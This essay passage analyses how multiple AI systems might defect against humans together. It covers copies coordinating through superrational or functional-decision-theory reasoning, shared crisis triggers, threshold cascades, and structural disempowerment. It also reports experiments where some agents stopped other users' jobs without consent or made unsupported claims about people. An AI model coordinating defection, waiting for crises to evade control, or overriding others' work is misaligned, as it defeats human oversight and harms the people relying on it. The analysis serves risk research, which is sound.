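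These experiments also leave out the strongest current models. Ballestero and colleagues collected their main data in November 2025. Tan and colleagues tested groups of more than 16 copies only with open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They point out that larger models learn faster from examples in their context, so other copies' actions could influence stronger systems more.

A better test of the coalition argument would use models from several developers, give them conflicting goals, penalize every participant heavily if a joint attempt failed, and let the strongest partner keep the gains if it succeeded. If the models still joined forces, that would be good evidence that separately built systems can form a coalition. If they coordinated only when doing so risked nothing and their partners were copies of themselves, their similarity would explain most of what the existing experiments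 have found.

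## Separate choices that fall the same way

Alder's and Cedar's models might turn on humans in the same week without ever exchanging a message. Their choices would be correlated, perhaps because they reason alike, because their developers trained them in similar ways, or because an event that week gave both the same opportunity. The models would not be a coalition, because neither would be relying on the other.

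Cutting every channel between the systems would not prevent them from making the same choice. But their choices can be more or less correlated, and a disaster requires enough systems to defect within the recovery window, so the strength and source of the correlation matter.

### One decision in twenty places

In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described inviting twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma by post. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or cheat, and that choice applied to their games with all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two cheats earned $1 each, and a cheat who met a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen friends cheated and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

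Hofstadter thought the cheats had reasoned badly. All twenty faced the same problem, so if they were equally rational, good reasoning would lead them all to the same answer. That left only two outcomes to compare, $57 each if everyone cooperated or $19 each if everyone cheated. He called this reasoning superrationality. In a passage quoted in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, he insists that it is "not an endorsement of any mystical kind of causality."

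Superrational players can act differently from one another. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to one of twenty thinkers, provided exactly one of them sends a telegram asking for it. If all twenty decide to send one, nobody wins. The superrational solution is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on a chosen number, which gives a 38 percent chance that exactly one arrives. Copies of an AI system that needed a single volunteer to probe human defences could use the same method.

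Yudkowsky and Soares later built a general theory, functional decision theory, on a similar intuition. It treats a decision as the output of a function, roughly as 56 is the output of 7 × 8, and the same function can run in several places. Two pocket calculators given 7 × 8 both show 56 because they run the same function, even though neither influences the other. An agent following the theory chooses the output that would have the best results, counting every place where the function runs.

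The pessimist's reply holds almost entirely for exact copies. Suppose the twenty systems in the threshold game are exact copies with the same information. A copy that follows functional decision theory compares only two outcomes, because either all twenty join or none do. A successful attack is worth 10 to each copy and abstaining is worth 0, so the copy joins without guessing what the others will do. The copies don't need to count as one agent. Each of Birch-2's copies wants only to keep itself running, but they would all rebel if the same reasoning led each of them to do so.

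Real copies match less reliably. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and copies doing different jobs have received different inputs. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies of one model matched only 72 percent of the time, even when they were trying to.

### The causal decision theorist's objection

According to causal decision theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the best effects, and the other player's choice is not an effect of the agent's own. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a player earns 1 more by cheating, whatever the other player does. A causal decision theorist therefore cheats even against an exact copy. The theorist can agree that the copy will almost certainly cheat too, but cooperating would not have changed that.

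Defenders of functional decision theory point out that two causal decision theorists predictably get 1 each, while two functional decision theorists get 2 each. Causal decision theorists reply that the game happens to reward a certain kind of reasoner, and that this doesn't make the reasoning correct. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

The objection is less reassuring for humans than it looks. Two identical causal decision theorists also choose alike, and both cheat. Their choices match because they are copies, and their decision theory affects only which choice they make. In the threshold game, causal decision theory doesn't even favour abstaining. Joining is the better action for a copy that expects the others to join. It knows that the other copies will do the same thing it does, but not what that will be, so all joining and all abstaining both remain possible equilibria.

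The objection has more force for systems from different developers. Hofstadter's friends Robert Axelrod, who had run well-known tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, and Martin Gardner, the mathematics writer, both defected. Hofstadter was disturbed that clear-headed people could follow his argument, grant it some validity and still reject it. Superrational reasoning helps only players who accept it and can tell that the others accept it too.

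It also works best when the players are in the same position. Fourny (2017) analyses superrational play in symmetric games, where everyone has the same options and payoffs, and proves that it meets conditions other theorists had proposed for players who regard their strategies as linked. Alder's and Cedar's models are unlikely to be in a symmetric game, since one may be under closer surveillance or have more to gain from winning.

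Separately trained AI systems may still reason alike, just as calculators from rival manufacturers all give 56 for 7 × 8. But multiplication has the same right answer for every calculator, while the right choice about whether to rebel depends on each system's goals and information.

Suppose a system thinks that the other nineteen will either reason as it does or abstain. As before, joining is worthwhile only if it is more than 75 percent sure that they will reason as it does. The system now has to guess how similar the others are to itself instead of what they will do, and it loses just as much if it guesses wrong.

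### How alike are different developers' models?

Developers train their models on much of the same text, use similar network designs and reward answers that similar kinds of people like. The resulting models probably have something in common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' wrong answers, because good models will agree on the right ones anyway. In one set of multiple-choice tests, taken by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Picking at random from the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second set, taken by 349 models and with more options per question, the models matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

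Models can easily share more wrong answers than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also tend to choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues' more worrying result is that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company. If the trend continues, the systems that could do the most damage would also be the most alike.

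*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in trading decisions. The study gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The rest of the trades were more similar among more capable models, and having the same developer made no significant difference. But the seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so one or two unusual models could have produced much of the trend.

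Ross and colleagues also show why larger numbers don't cure this problem. Suppose each of N models has errors with variance σ², and any two have errors with correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the second stays the same. In their data, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging an unlimited number of similar models would have reduced it only to 0.010.

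The highest figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o and older versions of Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events, and the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people, and concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

This figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If one forecaster always answers 40 percent and another always answers 60 percent, their errors are perfectly correlated, because each error is a fixed number minus the same outcome. This is true even though neither forecaster has learned from the other or thought about any question. It would be more informative to know whether the models departed from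 a sensible forecast in the same direction.

The evidence on open-ended writing has similar problems. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with unrelated responses scoring between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models, and some shared whole phrases.

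But two answers to the same question will be somewhat alike whoever writes them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues looked at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8, the original study's main threshold for convergence. The original study's own pairs passed this threshold two to three times as often, so answering the same request doesn't explain all of their similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80 percent of the responses compared it to a river. Neither team collected answers from people, who also often compare time to a river.

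### When the task causes the match

Software engineers have long known that independent work can produce matching mistakes. One way to make a program more reliable is to have several teams write it separately, then use the output that most versions agree on. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. In the experiment, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

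In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents built on models from several developers. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same piece of geometry. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

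Shared data may have made this mistake more likely, but it can't be the whole explanation, because human programmers in the earlier experiment had also made mistakes with certain pieces of geometry. Very different minds can fail on the same hard or ambiguous parts of a task. Redundancy still helped a good deal. A single program failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times, and about two thirds of the groups never failed.

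Developers trying to align AI systems may also make the same mistakes. For example, if several of them rewarded models for reporting success and rarely checked the reports, their models might all learn to prioritize appearing successful over succeeding, even if their training data had nothing in common.

### Similar answers and similar goals

None of these studies measured the models' goals, which could differ even when their answers and mistakes are similar. Two enemy generals who trained at the same academy and carry the same map will answer most military questions alike and make many of the same mistakes. Both may conclude that a bridge is worth taking, and they will fight over it for that reason. Cedar-1 and Cedar-2 could likewise agree about everything concerning land except whether to plant trees or crops on it.

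Pessimists have a particular reason not to treat similar answers as evidence of similar goals. If disloyal systems hide their aims, a loyal system and a disloyal one could give the same answers to every question in these studies, and so could two disloyal systems with completely different aims.

But systems don't need similar goals to make the same choice. Depositors may want their money for a wedding, a car or a new roof and still all withdraw it the day they hear the bank is in trouble. Similarly, power is useful to an AI system whether its goals concern theorems, forests or farmland. So neither a high nor a low correlation between the systems' answers settles whether they would defect together.

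A more relevant study would give models from several developers the same realistic opportunity to gain power, vary the circumstances, and record which models took it in each case, to see whether the same circumstances led all of them to take it. Some models might still recognise the test, but the study would at least measure correlation in power-seeking.

### A bad week for everyone

Systems with little in common can still respond to the same event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which discusses how to insure AI systems, separates this from other ways that many claims could arrive at once, such as a failure at a supplier that many customers depend on, or harmful interactions between agents. An outside event, such as a court ruling that makes AI developers liable for more kinds of harm, may raise losses across customers who have nothing to do with each other.

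In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how a shared shock could lead to an AI takeover through a "correlated automation failure." He thinks training could produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. At first these systems would make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one would fail badly, and an automated company might run off with the money. Eventually society would depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to behave well, because they would care more about their position after the catastrophe than about pleasing anyone before it.

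Christiano thinks this would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems would go wrong in response to the initial shock, making the disturbance worse and causing more systems to fail. He adds that people who were good at stopping small failures early might never see a medium-sized failure that could warn them.

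In his story, some systems defect by taking advantage of the crisis, while others malfunction because their surroundings no longer resemble their training. A delivery system that sends lorries over a bombed bridge, for example, has not tried to gain power. Only the systems that take advantage are making correlated choices, though people in the middle of such a crisis might find it very hard to tell the two kinds apart.

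The threshold game shows how a crisis could lead systems that had given no sign of trouble to attack. In the version where each system has slightly different private information, the systems attack only if five or fewer attackers would be enough to win. In normal times an attack needs fifteen, so all twenty abstain. Then a war ties up the people and machines that would have put down a rebellion, so five attackers become enough and all twenty join. Each has noticed the war and worked out that the others have noticed it too. They have not communicated, and their abilities and goals have not changed.

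False information can also act as a shared trigger. Ross and colleagues ran simulated markets in which AI traders traded alongside others who acted at random. Normally the AI traders made prices more accurate. In some runs, the researchers gave every AI trader the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the asset's displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI traders in the market, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. All the AI traders' orders pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but only 42 to 68 percent did when they were false, depending on the model.

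The traders in each market were copies of a single model, and the comments they read included explicit instructions to use a lower estimate, so it is not very surprising that they did. The experiment shows that models can act together very effectively in normal conditions and then all go wrong at once for the same reason, but it doesn't show that a rumour could turn different developers' models against humans.

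### The person with threshold 1

The trigger can also be another system's defection. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how one person's action can start a riot. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. A reckless person may have a threshold of 0, while a cautious person may wait for 80 others because the risk of arrest is lower in a bigger riot.

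In a crowd of 100 people, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 were replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would join.

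The two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting that a crowd of radicals rioted in the first case and that one demented troublemaker broke a window in the second, while solid citizens looked on. He warns against inferring what individuals are like from what the crowd does. In general, if F(x) is the share of the crowd with thresholds of x or less, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then

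r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

A visible defection by one AI system could make it less risky for others to join, by keeping defenders busy, or riskier for them to wait, if humans responded by inspecting every other system. Much depends on how quickly humans react. The riot in the first crowd grows by one person at a time, so police who arrive after ten steps face ten rioters. If they lead the first rioter away before anyone else moves, the riot ends, as it does in the second crowd.

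Diversity helps because a crowd with widely spread thresholds produces early rioters, who give the police time to respond. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a uniform crowd with no early rioters, in which every member has a threshold of 1. They are all eager to act, but they wait indefinitely for someone else to act first. Copies of one AI model could be in this position, and they would look peaceful.

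They might not stay that way for long. Suppose there are 100 such copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting by mistake in any given week (an invented figure). The chance that at least one does so is about 9.5 percent a week, and the others join as soon as they see it. The gradualists' hope that an impatient system will rebel early and give humans a warning depends on a delay between the first defection and the rest.

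Macy and Evtushenko simulated the effect of such mistakes. They drew groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25, and spread the thresholds so that the outcome in Granovetter's model is very sensitive to exactly who is present. When people followed their thresholds strictly, about a quarter of the riots spread to nearly everyone and the rest died out. When people sometimes acted against their thresholds, with an average error rate of about 3 percent, the riots reached everyone within about 25 rounds. In groups of 1,000 this took about 10 rounds, while the outcome in groups of ten remained hard to predict.

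A large group has more chances for a member to fill a gap by accident, which matters for AI models that run as many thousands of copies. However, the simulations had no police. If humans could shut down a system soon after it acted by mistake, many of these accidents would have no further effect.

### Twelve defections in one week

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a shared trigger. Suppose there are 20 AI systems, each of which defects in 5 percent of weeks, and they can overpower humans only if at least 12 defect in the same week. No sensible developer would accept a 5 percent rate, but round figures make the arithmetic easier to follow.

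If the systems choose independently, the chance that at least 12 defect in a given week is the sum of

C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ

for every k from 12 to 20, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k systems out of 20. This comes to about 2 in 100 billion. On average, humans would wait some 900 million years for it to happen.

Now suppose a shared trigger, such as a war or a major cyberattack, occurs in 1 percent of weeks, and each system defects with probability 0.7 in those weeks. To keep the average at 5 percent, each must defect in about 4.3 percent of ordinary weeks, since 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.043 is about 0.05. When the trigger occurs, the chance that at least 12 of the 20 defect is about 89 percent. The overall chance that at least 12 defect in the same week is about 0.01 × 0.89, or 0.9 percent, so the average wait for such a week is a little over two years.

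Each system's record looks the same in both cases, with a defection in about one week out of twenty. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) raises this problem for banks that run many agents on one underlying model. The agents together can exceed the risk a bank is willing to take even when each looks acceptable alone.

A shared trigger also makes quick recovery by humans less useful. If humans need four weeks instead of one to deal with a defection, 12 systems have four weeks in which to defect.

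| | Recovery takes one week | Recovery takes four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent choices | 2 in 100 billion | 1 in 21,000 |
| Shared trigger | 0.9% | 3.7% |

Recovering in one week instead of four makes a disaster about two million times less likely if the choices are independent, but only about four times less likely if they share a trigger, because most of the defections then come in the same week.

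Even with the trigger, the correlation between any two systems' weekly choices in this example is only 0.09, far below the 0.77 that Spiro found for forecasting errors. The same correlation can also accompany very different levels of danger. Suppose that a milder trigger occurs in 10 percent of weeks and moves each system to defect with probability of about 0.25, and that the systems defect less often in other weeks, so that each still defects in 5 percent of weeks overall. The correlation between any two is still 0.09, but the chance of 12 defections in a week is now about 1 in 12,500, roughly a hundredth of what it was with the rarer, stronger trigger. To tell the two cases apart, humans would need to know what the systems do in the worst weeks, which come about once every two years in the more dangerous case.

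## Loss of human control that no AI system chose

Humans could lose control even if no AI system attacks alone, no group of them acts as one agent or forms a coalition, and no crisis leads them to defect in the same week. Similarly, a bank can close after ten years of losing customers who never wished it any harm. A final question to ask about a predicted disaster is therefore whether it could happen without any AI system defecting.

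### Misuse, accident and structure

Discussions of AI risk often distinguish misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm, from accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that this distinction leaves out structural risk. A technology can change people's surroundings and incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

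One example is the European railway system before the First World War. Moving an army by rail depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise and could not mobilise only partially. According to one prominent view, this helped cause the war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian it had detected early enough to brake. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad, at a time when the chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

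Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate these explanations by asking what would have prevented the harm. Explanations based on misuse or accident identify one person or system that could have greatly reduced the danger by behaving differently, while structural explanations assume that such a change would have made little difference to the danger. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

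### Firms that automate to keep up

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied this kind of thinking to human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His main scenario, the production web, goes roughly like this:

1. Competing companies adopt software that makes more profitable decisions than human managers do.
2. Companies that keep their human managers fall behind, so nearly all of them automate.
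3. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, and eventually need nothing from anyone else.
4. Goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can make a legal case that the companies are harming consumers.
5. By the time people agree that the companies threaten human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.
6. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

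In Critch's second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks and governments keep better track of the companies, but countries with strict rules fall behind countries with loose ones. The ending stays the same because competition pushes towards it whichever job or company goes first. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even though different people take the lead, and anyone who wanders off comes back.

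The variations explain the idea well, but they are not evidence that the ending is likely, since Critch wrote all of them.

He also describes a much faster failure. Two countries each build an automated system to detect attacks and retaliate with full force, then one of the systems malfunctions and everybody dies. In another version, people make the final decision, but they act on false information from the faulty system and everybody still dies.

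### Getting what you can measure

The first half of Christiano's essay is about a slower problem than the correlated automation failure in the second half. Machine learning improves systems by trial and error, which works best for goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to reduce actual crime, because people can count the reports every week.

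People would use measures such as the number of complaints or a company's profits as stand-ins for what they wanted. As AI systems became more capable, improving those measures would become less likely to give people what they wanted. Automated law enforcement might eventually reduce complaints by hiding information and stopping people from complaining. Investors might own shares in very profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers tricked them into thinking they had succeeded.

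For a while, people would notice these problems and improve the measures. But that work would become too complicated for human reasoning, so people would hand it to systems trained in the same way. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

### When institutions stop needing people

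*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, people would no longer get most of their money from wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

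States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator can't mistreat everyone. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and equipped with automated police could be in a similar position, and would have much less to fear from a revolt. Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them, but one that AI systems passed to each other might survive.

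Oil is an imperfect precedent. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests that much depends on what institutions a country has when it stops needing its citizens' work.

Governments could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens who used to fund the government would depend on it just as they lost much of their power to influence it. This is probably the paper's best argument, because it explains how a sensible solution to one problem could make another worse. Giving people shares in AI companies might help, but they would still need courts and police to protect their ownership.

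Kulveit and colleagues say that institutions could gradually stop serving human interests without AI systems seizing power, even if every system did what it was instructed to do.

### Slow failures and unchosen ones

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as an attack by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms until society passes a critical threshold and can't recover. Her scenario for accumulative risk combines manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights.

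Accumulative and structural risk are different, because both slow and fast failures can be either deliberate or unintended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) blurs this distinction by classifying gradual loss of control as unintentional.

| | Some AI systems defect | No AI system defects |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | A coalition seizes power within a week | A malfunction sets off a war between automated defences |
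| Slow | Systems spend years quietly gaining influence that they intend to keep | Companies and governments gradually stop needing people |

The two slow cases could look almost identical from the outside for years. In both, AI systems would gradually do more of the work, make more of the decisions and control more of the money.

### The replacement test

One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine replacing every AI system with an equally capable one that serves its own user faithfully and honestly and has no aims of its own. Companies, laws and competitive pressures stay as they are. The failure is structural if humans still lose control; otherwise, some system's aims mattered.

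Replacing all the systems at once matters because Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question about changing one agent's behaviour can give the wrong answer here. If all twenty systems in the threshold game are disloyal and willing to attack, replacing one leaves nineteen, still more than the fifteen they need. The danger is unchanged, so the failure looks structural, even though every remaining system is trying to overthrow humans.

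Even if the systems' aims did matter, it is possible that none of them defected. A system trained to reduce reported crime might suppress complaints just because this lowers the figure. Calling it a defector requires evidence that it sought power.

A failure that would still happen after the replacement is structural only if no human was aiming for it either. If a general used an army of perfectly obedient robots to stage a coup, most people would lose control, but this would be misuse because the general chose it.

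The systems' aims will often account for only part of the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of humans losing control is 20 percent with the actual systems and 5 percent with faithful ones. Then three quarters of the danger comes from the systems' aims, and the other quarter would remain even if alignment research succeeded completely.

| Account | What happens if every system is faithful | Result |
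|---|---|---|
| Production web | Systems warn their owners and stop when told to, but a company that stops alone still loses business | Mixed |
| War between automated defences | Little changes, because the cause is a malfunction | Structural |
| Getting what you can measure | Advisers stop deceiving investors, and police systems stop hiding crime from officials who want to know about it | Mostly the systems' aims |
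| Gradual disempowerment | Companies and governments still need people less and less | Mostly structural |
| Accumulating harms | Assistants stop manipulating their own users, but criminals have obedient tools and workers still lose jobs | Mixed |

The production web depends on the systems' aims more than its name suggests. Critch says the companies' objectives could loosely be described as maximising production, but are really large, opaque networks of parameters left over from training. Competition explains why owners hand over control, but these objectives explain much of why they can't get it back, since software that faithfully served the owners would at least tell them if it was using up their oxygen.

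Christiano presents his story as what might happen "if we fail to solve intent alignment," so faithful systems would remove most of the problem. Some would remain, because a police chief who cared only about the crime figures would still get a system that improved those figures.

Gradual disempowerment survives the replacement best, but it exposes a gap in the test. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Such a system has no user to serve, so anyone applying the test has to decide whether its replacement would have an owner. If people had passed laws letting AI systems own themselves, it seems more reasonable to treat self-ownership as part of the structure.

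The pessimist's argument from motive would not apply to a purely structural failure, because the systems' good behaviour would have been sincere. Detecting deception therefore wouldn't help. The engineering argument would still apply, since people might lose control permanently the first time they let things go too far, but they would have better warning. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much popular content still comes from people. These figures would be fairly trustworthy if no system was trying to hide the trend. The gradualists' hope of correcting mistakes along the way is more reasonable here than against a conspiracy, provided that people act on what they see.

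### One agent each, or one for everyone

Some small-scale evidence suggests that groups of AI agents can produce bad results without trying to. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. In one of its four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that was too small to run all their AI jobs. The score was the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible result, averaged over 25 scenarios, each usually run 20 times.

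| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent, although no user wanted to waste the budget. Adding an agent whose only job was to direct the others raised the Claude teams' scores at every size.

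In another environment, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a particular request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In the teams, a member had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time when it ordered.

Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed attempts. Rerunning them under the same rules fixed 46 percent of Opus 5's failures, while preventing an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed 73 percent. This difference is good evidence of a structural cause, because the agents and their goals were the same and only the ordering rules changed.

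Some of the agents' behaviour was less innocent. When agents shared a budget, those running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. An agent that stops a stranger's job may be serving its own user faithfully, so this behaviour might persist under the replacement test. In more than half of the Claude teams' meal and trip runs, agents made unsupported claims about people, which is harder to excuse. The study doesn't establish that these claims, or the agents' habit of overriding each other's orders, caused the poor results.

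### Nine agents and a hospital

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams with no conflicting interests, in which every agent ran on the same Claude model and worked towards a shared goal. In one task, a manager and eight coders built a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and every missed case was fatal.

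The team could not meet both of its targets, which were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Even a perfect program that treated only 27 of them and discharged everyone else would have cost $1,445 per patient. The program therefore reflected how its builders had traded lives against money.

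Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, built programs that caught a smaller share of the cases than a single agent's programs did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the others. But greater capability didn't always widen the gap. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the rest.

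Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis result mainly to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own part of the program, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours removed 84 percent of the gap. On the news task, this explanation held up consistently for only one model.

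The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of overall safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help.

This shows that individually well-behaved agents can together make a product that is less safe than a single agent's choice. The two goals were incompatible, so a team that saved more money was still pursuing a goal it had been given. The study also tested only one developer's models.

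A third experiment isolates the effect of structure. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs using shared resources. Each agent's prompt contained a number, and the members of a group all saw the same number in one condition and different numbers in the other. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts and differed only in how the researchers sorted them into groups. Groups that saw different numbers completed more jobs on average with two of the models, 7.25 instead of 5.12 for one and 7.25 instead of 5.50 for the other. A third model made the same choice whatever number it saw. Agents that saw the same number had presumably made the same choice too often and got in each other's way.

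Nobody lost control of anything important in these experiments, and people could have quickly repaired the damage. The successful fixes also relied on someone with the authority to appoint a leader or change the rules. The world economy has no such person, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems which arise on their own may not have one either.

### Would faithful systems find a way out?

Christiano replied to Critch that the production web would basically stop being a problem if each AI system reliably did what its own user wanted. Owners don't want to suffocate, and their systems could warn them of the danger and help them negotiate with other owners. Other researchers make a similar point about the accidental war. If AI systems are good enough for governments to trust them with nuclear weapons, they should be good enough to predict that automatic retaliation might end in disaster.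 Governments might still trust them too much, perhaps because the systems had done well at other tasks.

Christiano also doubts that competition would eliminate people who spent some of their wealth on human needs. Suppose everybody else reinvests 99 percent of their income, while one family reinvests 95 percent and lives on the rest. He estimates that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the family's share of it would have fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by only about a third, and the family ends up nearly 7,000 times richer.

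Critch argues that companies will release AI systems once the systems are reliable enough to give their users an edge, which takes less reliability than keeping humans in charge of the economy. A business culture focused only on output could spread through one country, and other countries would have to copy it to keep up. Each step might be too small to prompt negotiation. Christiano asks why that culture would win, since people who care about human welfare can invest just as heavily and use the same methods.

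Christiano seems to have the better argument about markets. But the family in his example keeps its property. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the state, a family whose work, taxes and military service nobody needs may not be able to count on keeping it. Their case for structural disempowerment therefore looks stronger for governments than for companies.

Faithful AI systems wouldn't necessarily make people cooperate. A company's faithful assistant would help it lobby against rules that cost it money. Governments have so far avoided nuclear war, which would be an obvious disaster for all of them. They have done much worse at limiting climate change, where each gains by leaving the effort to others. Gradual disempowerment is probably more like climate change, because no single step is very frightening.

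Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes things worse. Societies also push back, and people might resist before the most advanced systems arrive, because they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Jedlička is right that a forecast of a smooth decline should explain why nobody successfully opposes it. Kulveit and colleagues partly explain this by arguing that automated surveillance and police could stop protests before they became effective. Resistance would have to come before that automation. It might also backfire, since a government that fears unrest has a good reason to automate its police sooner.

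### Does it end in a takeover anyway?

Some researchers doubt that structure alone could keep humans out of power permanently. People can usually repair a system that doesn't resist. For example, YouTube originally designed its recommendation system to maximise clicks, and later changed it to learn from other kinds of feedback. On this view, the loss becomes permanent only when AI systems fight to keep their influence, so these scenarios are ordinary takeovers that begin slowly. Christiano largely agrees about his own story, and considers misaligned power-seeking the main way the problem would become permanent.

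One reply is that people can also make a bad arrangement hard to change. Fossil fuels are hard to give up because so many people depend on them or profit from them, even though oil wells can't resist being shut down. Similarly, automated police could faithfully protect a government that no longer needed its citizens. But some humans would then still be in control and choosing to exclude the rest, which is closer to misuse than to a failure that nobody chose.

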